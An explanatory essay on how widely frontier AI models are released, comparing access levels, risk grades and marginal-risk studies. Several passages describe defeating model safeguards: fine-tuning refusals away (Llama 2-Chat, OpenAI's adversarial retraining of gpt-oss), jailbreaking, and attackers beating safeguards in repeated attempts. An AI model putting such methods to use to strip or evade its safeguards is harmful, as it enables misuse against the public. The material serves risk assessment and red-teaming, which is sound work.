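# Wider access to frontier AI models: misuse, loss of oversight and the case for broader red-teaming

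## What access to a model means

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. Frontier models are foundation models at or near the highest capability of their day, and a few well-funded companies build nearly all of them. The developer of each new model decides how much of it to share and with whom. Anthropic, which makes Claude, kept its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns, a case that Zhang (2026) cites in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. By contrast, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI let anyone download its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

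People have argued over how widely to release AI models since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for some months. Advocates of wide access say that it lets more outsiders test a model, find its flaws and build on it. Critics answer that fraudsters and hackers get the same access, and that the developer loses the means to stop them. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), published in December 2023 by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank, tried to make the argument more exact. It replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with a scale of seven levels of access, and rated six categories of risk at each. The scale is still useful for working out who can do what with a model, but some of its examples are wrong, and developers now release models in ways it doesn't cover.

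### The parts of a model

A model can be written as a function, y = f(x; w), where x is an input such as a question and y is an output such as an answer. (Strictly, a language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software picks one and repeats the step until the answer is complete.) The architecture, f, is the layout of the many simple computations between input and output, and the weights, w, are the numbers those computations use. Inference code carries out the calculation for a given input. Training code finds the weights. It runs an example from the training data through the model, compares the result with the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

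A person who has a model's architecture and training code, but not its weights, still has to train it. Few organisations have the computing power for that, according to *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A person who also has the weights can run the model on any sufficiently large computer. This requires inference code, but a competent programmer can write it or ask a chatbot to. Microsoft researchers once withheld part of this code because they worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text. They published the model without the code that turns its calculations into words. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that this did not solve the problem, because users either could get no text from the model at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and had full use of the model.

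Outsiders can search a model's training data for biases or private material. If they also have the training code, they can repeat the training and change it. They don't need the data or the code to use a finished model.

Someone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. Because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, it takes a tiny fraction of the data and computing used in the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, but the same method can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

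Refusals are one kind of safeguard, or measure against harmful use. A trained refusal is a disposition in the model's weights and is copied along with them. Other safeguards run outside the model, on the developer's servers. They include filters that screen prompts and answers, account monitoring, limits on the number of requests, and bans. Developers and outsiders test these safeguards by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm so that the flaw can be fixed.

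### IST's seven levels

Brammer built on two earlier works. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) placed releases from 2018 to 2022 on a scale of six options, from fully closed to fully open, and argued that each step towards openness makes outside research easier and control harder. Underlying this scale is a distinction Shevlane had drawn earlier, between a model as a file that people can copy and as a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

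At level 0 (fully closed), nobody outside the developer can use the model, and sometimes only one team inside can. Brammer gives DeepMind's Gopher and Google's Imagen as examples. The developer can change or scrap such a model at will. Outsiders may not know the model exists. If they do, they know only what the developer chooses to show them, which may be a flattering selection of outputs.

Level 1 is the publication of a paper. Readers still cannot run the model, but they learn that a capability is possible and perhaps how to get it, since some papers give the training settings or the code for cleaning the data. Brammer thinks this mainly benefits people with enough skill to apply the method but not enough to have discovered it. The developer keeps full control of the model but cannot control how others use the ideas.

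Level 2 is the query API, an interface through which outsiders send requests to a model on servers that the developer controls. The user writes a prompt and gets an output, but cannot see how the model produced it. The developer can log, filter and limit requests, quickly replace the model, and cut off a customer. Brammer mistakenly gives "ChatGPT-2" as an example. No such product existed, and her footnote cites a paper on GPT-2, which OpenAI released for download. GPT-3 would have been a suitable example, because OpenAI first offered it through an API that accepted only queries.

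With modular API access (level 3), the model stays on the developer's servers, but the user, typically a researcher, also learns something about its inputs or training method, or can examine selected components. The developer can still log everything, trace harm to an account and withdraw access. Brammer stipulates that controls at this level prevent fine-tuning. She still sees a danger of reverse engineering, because a researcher may infer enough about the components to help someone rebuild the model.

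At level 4, gated download, the user applies or registers, usually accepts terms of use, and then receives the model's files. Meta released OPT-175B this way. From this level on, the user can run the model offline, alter it and remove safety features. The developer may know who took a copy and can revoke that person's permission to use it, but cannot see what happens on their machine or delete anything from it.

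At level 5, anyone can download the files. The developer can count the downloads but knows little about who made them. It may still withhold some components, most often the training data.

At level 6, fully open, the developer withholds nothing, so outsiders can study and repeat the whole process of making the model. The standard example is BLOOM, a multilingual model from BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers. If a flaw is found in BLOOM, BigScience can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

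Some steps matter much more than others. The user gains some insight between levels 2 and 3, or 5 and 6, but the developer loses the ability to intervene between levels 3 and 4. Zhang, who uses a similar spectrum, draws his only dividing line at the point where the public can get the weights.

### Why a release of weights is permanent

A developer that hosts a model can update its filters, revoke accounts or shut the system down, because every use passes through the developer's machines. It can't do this for copies that people download and run elsewhere. The file list for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* shows that the model is a set of 96 files, most of them about 17 gigabytes. Anyone who has copied these files has the same model as Moonshot and can copy it again.

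Shevlane gives two reasons why control works for a service but fails for information. Someone who shares information cannot take it back, which is a problem when nobody can forecast what a technology will do in combination with tools that do not exist yet. Recipients also pass information on, as Meta found in early 2023 with LLaMA, a language model it meant to give to approved researchers case by case. About a week after Meta began taking requests, the weights were circulating on the open internet. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but according to Solaiman they leaked after 12 days. Restricting who can download a model therefore slows its spread but does not make the release reversible.

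Permanence can also benefit users. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that people who run a model themselves can keep the same version for as long as they like, keep their data private and avoid depending on a supplier. A research group that wants to repeat an experiment in three years has good reason to prefer running its own copy to using an API whose owner may retire the model.

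Hosting does not protect a model perfectly either. Thieves can steal weights from a server, and customers can train a new model on the hosted model's answers. Shevlane calls this second practice model stealing, and developers try to limit it with quotas. Still, a developer that finds its hosted model under attack can respond the same day, whereas precautions for publicly released weights are useful only before the upload. OpenAI took such a precaution in August 2025, when it assessed how well its gpt-oss models resisted tampering before releasing their weights.

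### Breadth and depth

The seven levels mostly measure depth of access, which is how much of a model a person can see or change. Breadth of access is the number of people who may use it. A popular chat product lets many people use a model but see or change almost none of it, whereas an outside audit lets a few people examine its internal workings. Shevlane describes a version of such an audit in which the researcher has no direct access to the model. The researcher sends the developer an analysis program, and the developer runs it and returns the results.

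Publishing a model's weights gives everyone deep access in principle, but in practice people need the hardware to run it. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues found that running Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest downloadable model, took at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors, with the weights stored at reduced precision. At about $25,000 each, the processors would cost $200,000, not including a server to put them in. Kimi K3 is larger, and its weights alone, at 1.56 terabytes, would fill twelve of NVIDIA's larger H200 processors. Those would cost some $384,000 at the prices Solaiman and colleagues used, though this is a rough estimate because prices change a lot. Small models need much less hardware. Solaiman and colleagues note that a cut-down version of DeepSeek's R1, with 8 billion parameters, runs on a personal computer.

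Most people who want to use a large open model will therefore rent it from a company that has the processors. Llama 3.1 405B cost $5 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $16 per million of output through an API at the time, which nearly anyone can afford. A good interface lets even more people use a model, including those with bad intentions, because it spares them the technical work. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) mentions that the man who blew up a Cybertruck in January 2025 had used ChatGPT, which he could do without access to the model's weights. Retraining a model to remove its refusals does require the weights, or at least an API that allows fine-tuning. So breadth and depth of access enable different abuses, and a single number for "access" doesn't show which of the two has grown.

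### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Newspapers and some developers call such models "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, requires that a licence not restrict who may use the program or for what purpose. Its AI definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, and access to whatever is needed to modify it. Meta described Llama 2 as open source, although its licence put a condition on the largest companies and barred people from using the model to train other models.

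Weights also differ from source code. A programmer can read source code and see what the program will do, whereas weights are billions of numbers, produced by training, that a person can't understand by reading them. The Linux Foundation, which supports open software, has tried to capture the difference with a list of 17 components and three classes of openness. The lowest class requires the architecture, the weights and basic documentation under open licences. The middle class adds the code for training and testing plus key datasets, and the highest adds the raw training data, a full research paper and intermediate versions of the model.

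Brammer places Mistral 7B, a small model that the French company Mistral released in September 2023, at level 6 of IST's scale, beside BLOOM. But level 6 requires every component to be available, and Mistral does not appear to have published the model's training data. The OECD classes Mistral 7B as open-weight with a permissive licence, which corresponds to level 5. The error probably comes from Brammer's list of components, which includes architecture, weights, code and algorithms but omits training data, even though she mentions datasets a few pages later as something a developer might withhold. The difference between the two levels matters little to someone who wants to misuse the model, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what went into it.

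### Current models on the scale

OpenAI's gpt-oss is easy to classify. The OECD lists it as open-weight, and level 5 describes it well enough. OpenAI does not release the weights of its flagship models, however, so levels have to be assigned to individual models rather than to companies.

Access to Kimi K3 changed level within a fortnight. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot launched the model in mid-July 2026 as a hosted service, which is level 2, and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand was so heavy. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights, after which anyone with enough computing power could run the model "without interacting with its maker", as the technology blog Interconnected put it.

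Level 5 fits K3 only roughly, because Brammer defines that level as download without tracking, payment or terms of use. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants permission free of charge, but a clause quoted by Willison (2026) requires some companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. It applies to companies that sell access to models as a service and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently saying "open weight" rather than "open source".

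The same post reports that seven providers were already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, most of them at Moonshot's price. The chip maker NVIDIA also offers it, under its own terms of service. A customer of one of these firms sends prompts and gets answers, as at level 2, but Moonshot, the developer, is not involved. Only the host can log, filter and ban, and a customer who dislikes one host's rules can move to another or, with enough money, run the model without a host. By the OECD's count, open-weight models made up about 55 per cent of all foundation models offered commercially through APIs in April 2025.

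The scale also has no level for customers who fine-tune a model through an API. Solaiman lists fine-tuning among the functions that a developer may add to an API, and Shevlane argued that a developer could vet each proposed change and make it on the customer's behalf. These customers change the model's behaviour without ever seeing its weights. They have more depth of access than level 2 allows, but level 3 excludes fine-tuning by definition.

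Brammer also uses "structured access" differently from Shevlane, who originated the term. She applies it to a gradual widening of access over time, with GPT-2 as the example. Shevlane means controlled use of a model, with limits on who may do what, instead of handing over its weights. He says explicitly that GPT-2 does not qualify, because OpenAI released successive versions with no control over modification. The confusion matters because staged release ends with the weights in public hands, which structured access is meant to avoid.

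Some developers let only chosen users query a model. Solaiman treated this gating as a separate decision, which a developer can combine with a hosted service, an API or a download. IST's scale includes gating only for downloads, so a closed model for a few dozen vetted organisations and a chat product for hundreds of millions of people are both at level 2. The scale also misses differences created by tiered access, which Shevlane lists among the options of a developer that hosts its model. Suppose a developer offers one model through one API but relaxes the safeguards for a few vetted security researchers, who then get help with hacking that the model refuses to everybody else. The researchers see no more of the weights than other customers do, and both groups are at level 2. Neither breadth nor depth captures the large difference in how much harm they could do with the model.

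## How policy studies rate the risk at each level of access

IST spent six months gathering expert opinion before grading the risks at its seven levels of access. Brammer and her colleagues held closed-door meetings with AI developers and researchers, interviewed experts, and sent a survey to people at leading AI companies, think tanks and universities. A working group then debated the grades over many rounds. The resulting table covers six kinds of risk at each level, with five grades from low to high.

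Malicious use covers fraud, disinformation, state surveillance and attacks on infrastructure. In a race to the bottom, developers skimp on safety to release their models before their rivals do. Capability overhang refers to abilities that a model has but its developer did not foresee. A compliance failure occurs when people do not follow a model's safeguards, its terms of use or the law, or when nobody can enforce them. Loss of human oversight, which Brammer calls taking the human out of the loop, means that a model makes decisions and acts on them without a person checking. Reinforcing bias is the risk that a model trained on skewed data will deepen existing discrimination.

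| Risk | Source | 0: closed | 1: paper | 2: query API | 3: modular API | 4: gated download | 5: ungated download | 6: fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Upstream | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Downstream | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Upstream | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
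| Compliance failure | Both | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Loss of human oversight | Both | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Upstream | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Upstream risk comes from the model and its developer, and downstream risk comes from what users do. Brammer expects upstream risk to grow through a developer's neglect, such as failing to enforce a safety rule, and downstream risk to grow through users' actions, such as fine-tuning a model for fraud. She uses the labels to show whom a law or technical fix should target. They also affect her grades, because she assumes that leading AI companies have more money and skill than users, even organised criminals. She therefore grades the risk of malicious use as low at level 1, where a criminal who has read the paper would still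 have to build the model.

The risk of malicious use rises to low-medium at level 2, because users can jailbreak a model (get past its refusals with inventive prompts). It rises to medium-high once people can download the model. Registration at level 4 does not change this grade, because gated models can leak. The risk of capability overhang rises slightly at level 1, because a developer cannot control what readers do with a paper. It falls again at levels 2 and 3, where the developer can watch how people use the model and cut them off. Compliance failure and loss of oversight have the same grade as each other at every level, and both stay low for as long as the developer runs the model.

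The largest change comes between levels 3 and 4, where five of the six rows rise, capability overhang by three grades, and only bias falls. This makes sense because the developer loses control at that step. Four rows also rise by a grade between levels 5 and 6, which is harder to justify, because the training data adds little that would help someone misuse a model whose weights they already have. Brammer supports the high grade for malicious use at level 6 by citing an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. But Meta did not release Llama 2's training data, so the model belongs at level 4 or 5, and the experiment supports a high grade there just as well.

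### The race to the bottom

Brammer's grade for this row assumes a winner-takes-all market, in which the most widely adopted model gains market share and profits at the expense of the others. A developer that is behind then has a strong reason to release early and test less.

Her grades mostly follow how much a rival can learn. Rivals learn little from a closed model, and reverse-engineering a model from its API answers is expensive, so levels 0 and 2 are low. Level 1 is medium because competitors may learn from a paper what a model can do and where they could save effort. Access to a model's components at level 3 has a similar effect. When a model is available for download, every company can start from it, and a leading developer has to beat it to stay ahead. Gating the download at level 4 helps a little, because the developer can refuse to give competitors the files.

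The assumption matters because extra safety testing costs developers much less profit when they share the market, as an invented example shows. Suppose two companies compete for $10 billion in profit, and three more months of safety testing would lower a company's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points. If the winner takes everything, the testing costs 20 per cent of $10 billion, or $2 billion in expected profit. If the winner gets $6 billion and the runner-up $4 billion, first place is worth only $2 billion more than second, and the same testing costs $400 million.

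Free downloads could also shrink the prize, because the winner can't charge much for its model if anyone can get a nearly equivalent one for nothing. With a prize of $3 billion, the delay would cost $600 million even if the winner took all of it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the US president from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), mentions that reliance on open models might weaken the incentive to pay for expensive research. That would slow the race. But a developer that expects a free competitor within months may hurry to earn what it can before then, which is closer to what Brammer has in mind.

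A more basic problem with the row is that its grades track the flow of technical information and leave out the pressure a company feels when it loses customers to a competitor. A company can feel that pressure without seeing inside the competitor's model. Brammer writes that an "all-out race" among the leading companies was already under way in 2023, and that these companies tended to offer their models through chat products and APIs. That is level 2, where she grades the risk of a race as low.

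NTIA doubts that open weights will change much among the developers of the most advanced models, because few organisations have the computing power to join them. It expects a larger effect on companies that build products on models, since they save the cost of developing a model or paying to use one. It also warns that a company may give a model away to dominate, by getting everybody else to build on its technology and pushing competitors out. Openness could therefore make the market for applications more competitive without much changing the race at the frontier. Brammer concedes that race dynamics are complex and hard to predict, and the high grades at levels 5 and 6 depend on the assumption about winners.

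### Bias

The grades for bias go up and down because Brammer combines how many people a biased model reaches with how easily outsiders can spot the bias. At level 0 nobody outside can check the model, but the developer may build products on it, so the grade is medium-high. Level 2 is the worst case in the row because ChatGPT already had millions of users, who couldn't see the data or design behind its answers. At level 3 the users are fewer and more expert, can examine more of the model, and are less likely to act blindly on its answers.

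Downloadable models get a medium grade for bias. Brammer reasons that few people have the hardware to run one, and that those who do can inspect it more closely. But some people will keep using a biased version after the developer has corrected it. Full openness at level 6 gives researchers the best chance of tracing a bias to its source, but leaves the developer no way to find people still using the biased version. She judges that these two effects roughly cancel out. Bias is the only row with a lower grade at level 6 than at level 0.

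Brammer's assumption about small audiences is out of date, because people can now rent open-weight models from commercial hosts. A popular model could reach as many people as the chat products she graded high. Researchers can still inspect the model, which should count in its favour, but most of its users will be in the same position as users at level 2.

The low grade at level 1 is also odd. Publishing a paper does not change who uses a model or what the model outputs. A paper helps outsiders look for bias only if it discloses something relevant, which Brammer assumes papers usually do. Developers also tend to publish a paper alongside another form of access. BigScience published a paper about BLOOM and released the whole model, so BLOOM fits both level 1 (low) and level 6 (medium). Brammer gives no rule for combining the two grades.

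NTIA also found that openness can increase or reduce bias. Outside researchers can test an open model for discrimination, and NTIA points to a long history of collaborative testing in the US civil rights community. But a company can remove a developer's safeguards against bias through further training, then use the model in lending, health care or criminal sentencing with little oversight. US civil rights law applies to commercial users of both open and closed models, though a regulator can enforce it only if it knows that a company is using a model.

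NTIA also describes a risk it calls algorithmic monoculture. If most employers screened applicants with the same model, a person whom that model wrongly marked down would have trouble finding work anywhere. Open weights give companies more models to choose from, but the problem would return if they all chose the same open model. NTIA concluded that nobody yet knew whether open models substantially change the risk of discrimination. Brammer's medium grades at levels 4 to 6 are compatible with that conclusion, but they look more definite than the evidence allows.

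### How much the grades can support

The grades are expert judgements, and Brammer acknowledges that the working group used its own opinion where research was lacking. It relied entirely on opinion for the row on human oversight, because it knew of no study that had found such an outcome. Brammer names fifteen contributors and says that others preferred to stay anonymous. She does not report how many people answered the survey or how much the group's members disagreed, so readers cannot tell whether a "medium" was a common view or a compromise between "low" and "high".

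She also does not define the grades by a probability or an amount of harm, so it is safer to compare cells within a row than between rows. A medium risk of bias and a medium risk of malicious use may involve very different amounts of damage, and adding up the grades in a column would be meaningless.

One of her rules is to treat the risk as greater where something is unknown, which raises the grades. This is a sensible precaution when a decision is irreversible, as a release of weights is. But developers know least about what happens to their models at levels 4 to 6, where openness begins, so the rule raises the grades there whether or not anyone has observed more harm. Someone who treated the unknowns as neutral could grade those levels lower on the same evidence.

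Brammer grades only risks, but elsewhere in the study she discusses benefits, including better cyber defence, faster science, outside scrutiny and more competition. She argues that the risks should be taken more seriously because most of the benefits are downstream and need time and money from many people, while one person or a small group can do serious harm, sometimes with few new resources. She adds that developers could secure some of the benefits in other ways, such as controlled access for selected users.

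That argument is persuasive for catastrophic misuse, where one success may be enough, but weaker for the everyday advantages of open models. A hospital that runs its own model to keep patients' records private benefits from the first day, without waiting for society to reorganise. Brammer also leaves the balance between cyber attack and cyber defence to a separate project, so the malicious-use row counts a model's help to hackers but not its help to defenders. NTIA mentions cyber-threat detection tools made by fine-tuning open models. A grade of "high" therefore can't show whether a release would do more harm than good.

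The most serious limitation is that the table doesn't account for how capable a model is. BLOOM, a level 6 model from 2022, gets the highest grade for malicious use. A frontier model behind a query API gets low-medium, although it could probably help a skilled criminal far more. Brammer was writing about highly capable models, so it is fairer to read the table as a comparison of the ways to release one such model. Read that way, the table can help a developer decide what to do with a new model, but it doesn't help compare models with different abilities.

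A model's capability affects how much the grades differ between levels of access, as well as how high they are overall. A model that cannot help design a biological weapon is no more useful for that purpose as a download than behind an API. NTIA judged in 2024 that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than sources on the internet did. If that was right, the risk of this misuse hardly depended on access at the time. For a model that did give more help, the step from level 3 to level 4 might matter more than anything else in the table.

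### What other studies concluded

Other studies tie the risk of open release to a model's capability. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that open release had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI, but that some models likely to arrive soon could be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They were concerned with models that perform about as well as people, or better, across a broad range of mental tasks, and with extreme harms such as new biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. They accepted that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the worst of these harms, and that a model too risky to release at first might become safe to release later as society's defences improve.

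A comparison with ordinary software is central to their case. Publishing a program's code usually helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can look for bugs and a patch fixes them. Seger and colleagues give four reasons to expect the balance to shift towards attackers as foundation models become more capable. First, attackers can disable an open model's safeguards and may be able to train new dangerous abilities into it. Second, they learn about weaknesses they would have struggled to find otherwise. Third, research into a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and there is often no simple fix. Fourth, developers cannot make anyone adopt the fixes they do produce, and people exploiting a flaw have a strong reason not to adopt them.

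These are good reasons to think the balance shifts, but they do not establish how far it shifts, or at what level of capability the harm would exceed the benefit. Seger and colleagues therefore want developers to assess the risks before a release, including those from fine-tuning by others, and to consider alternatives such as staged release and controlled access for researchers. Where the stakes are high enough, they want governments to enforce safety measures through licensing, liability or fines.

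NTIA addressed the harder question of whether the US government should restrict open weights. An executive order of October 2023 had called for the report, which NTIA based largely on 332 public comments and on consultations that included two public events. In July 2024, it concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the option of restricting some future models. This differs from Brammer's conclusion partly because she compared levels of access with one another, whereas NTIA weighed marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do, against marginal benefit.

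The executive order's definition also excluded some of the best evidence from NTIA's main verdict. It covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which NTIA treated as a minimum of 10 billion. But people were already using much smaller open models, including the 860-million-parameter Stable Diffusion 1.5, to make sexual images of children and intimate images of adults without their consent. NTIA discussed such images and found that open models had increased this risk beyond what closed models and older tools allowed. Its verdict of "insufficient evidence" therefore applies to large models, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding that open weights have caused no additional harm.

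*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar position after the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, brought together experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for several days in Italy. Its eighteen signatories saw no compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. They called this judgement tentative because nobody had a good way to assess the overall effects of open or closed models. They also described small models designed for harm as a neglected problem. For a small subset of models, mostly future ones, they favoured "precautionary friction", such as opening a model up in stages.

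Brammer grades compliance failure as low at levels 2 and 3 because the developer is there to enforce the rules. Bateman and colleagues also observe that developers' monitoring and enforcement were immature, uneven and hard for outsiders to see, so it was difficult to know how often closed models were safer in practice. Later tests partly support this doubt. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The developer of a hosted model can still respond to such an attack, so the closed levels probably deserve a lower grade than the open ones, but "low" seems too generous for a developer that does little monitoring.

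The full report that followed in February 2026 did not settle the dispute over release. More than 100 experts wrote it, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They reviewed the scientific evidence but made no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reports their finding that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. This supports the direction of Brammer's grades for malicious use and compliance failure, but does not show how much additional misuse results.

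The OECD's 2025 primer likewise recommends that policymakers weigh the marginal benefits and risks of open weights, and proposes no general rule for or against them. Its count of commercially offered models shows how common open-weight models have become, but does not measure how many people misuse them.

All of these bodies accept that open weights make misuse harder to control, and none proposes a general ban on open release. Their agreement counts for less, however, because some of the same people took part in several of the studies. Elizabeth Seger, Markus Anderljung and Aviv Ovadya contributed to IST's working group and also co-wrote the 2023 paper on highly capable models. Seger also signed the Carnegie paper, as did Irene Solaiman, whose scale Brammer had adapted. NTIA's consultation was open to anyone and the international report drew on a far larger group, so those two are better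 evidence of a wide consensus.

The studies differ mainly over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Seger and colleagues want developers to hold back a highly capable model until they have assessed how it could be misused. NTIA preferred to keep release legal and monitor for risks, but it recognised that proof that a model is too dangerous to release may appear only after somebody has released it. It therefore proposed treating the best closed models as an early warning, because it expected open models to match them within months or years. The *International AI Safety Report* update of November 2025 put this gap at less than a year. A government relying on the warning would have only that long to notice a dangerous ability in a closed model, assess it and act before an open model had the same ability. NTIA said in 2024 that the US government did not yet have the capacity to do this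 for many of the risks.

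## Marginal risk: what a release adds to existing dangers

Marginal risk, the standard that NTIA applied, is the expected harm if a developer releases a model minus the expected harm if it doesn't. This can be written as ΔR = E[H | release] − E[H | no release], where H is the harm over some period and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood. Both terms describe a world that already has web search, earlier open models, closed models behind APIs and whatever defences people have built. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk, because many videos already teach it.

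An invented example shows what goes into the two terms. Suppose fraudsters attempt an email scam 1,000 times a month, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $100,000 a month. If a new open model raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the loss rises to $180,000, so the marginal risk is $80,000 a month. If email providers respond with better filters that cut the success rate to 2.5 per cent, the marginal risk falls to $50,000. A model can therefore add harm by attracting more fraudsters as well as by making each of them more effective, and a study that only measures how convincing the model's emails are will miss part of the effect.

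Marginal risk should be expressed as an amount of harm, not a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The six steps, applied to one threat

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought marginal risk to the centre of the debate about open weights, partly in response to studies that had estimated only the first term. Stanford HAI's plain summary, published in 2024 under the same title and by the same authors, gives an example from October 2023. Researchers at MIT studied what a malicious user could learn from an open model about making pandemic pathogens, and concluded that society must avoid the spread of model weights. They had not checked how much of this information was already on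 the internet. When the research institute RAND and OpenAI compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, those with the model did not do significantly better.

To prevent such gaps, Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps adapted from the way computer security experts analyse threats. They applied the steps to sexual images made by altering photographs of people without their consent.

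1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people behind it and their resources. Here they are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who target public figures or people they know.
2. **Estimate the existing risk without open models.** People had used Photoshop for this purpose for years. Simpler AI tools followed, including a Telegram bot that produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
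3. **List the existing defences.** Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. Restricting the software was already difficult, because it had spread widely and ran on ordinary computers.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and once somebody shares the result, people with no technical skill can use it. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, whereas users of an open model can easily get round the block. Several real cases had already caused clear harm.
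5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.** Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so keeping them out of people's hands is not feasible. Authorities and platforms can still go after models that somebody has tailored to this purpose, and after the images themselves.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have robust safeguards, people can keep misusing the old ones. Nobody knew how well new laws would work against images that circulate through anonymous or encrypted channels.

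Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here and that good defences would be hard to find. They applied the same steps to the automated search for software vulnerabilities and found a low marginal risk. Hackers already had tools for this, there was no evidence that they had used open models successfully, and defenders could use the models too. But this assessment dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and that better models do not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests a shift towards attackers, at least in the short term.

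He also finds that developers often do the first step badly, testing whether a model helps "an attacker" without specifying the attacker's skill, prior knowledge, money, equipment, organisation or time. The answer can depend heavily on these. An explanation of basic laboratory technique might help an amateur a lot but be of no use to a state weapons programme.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that open models have increased the risk. Their approach puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a danger, whereas Brammer's rule for unknowns puts it on whoever wants to release.

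By design, the steps also include no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and they cover only dangers that somebody has thought of.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Developers of open models have usually reported how often a new model refuses harmful requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the model, because an attacker can train the refusals away. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore trained the model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

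OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, they first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests, which cut refusals almost to zero and left its general abilities largely intact. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it practiced on hacking challenges.

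They then compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though some of its leads were small enough to be due to chance. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

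The cybersecurity training raised gpt-oss's scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, all the models scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches too early, more than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

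Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparisons behind it are rough. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so they probably understated what an attacker could get from those models and overstated the lead of gpt-oss. That would make the release look riskier than it is, but other limitations would make it look safer. They acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, and a real attacker would have years to improve on both.

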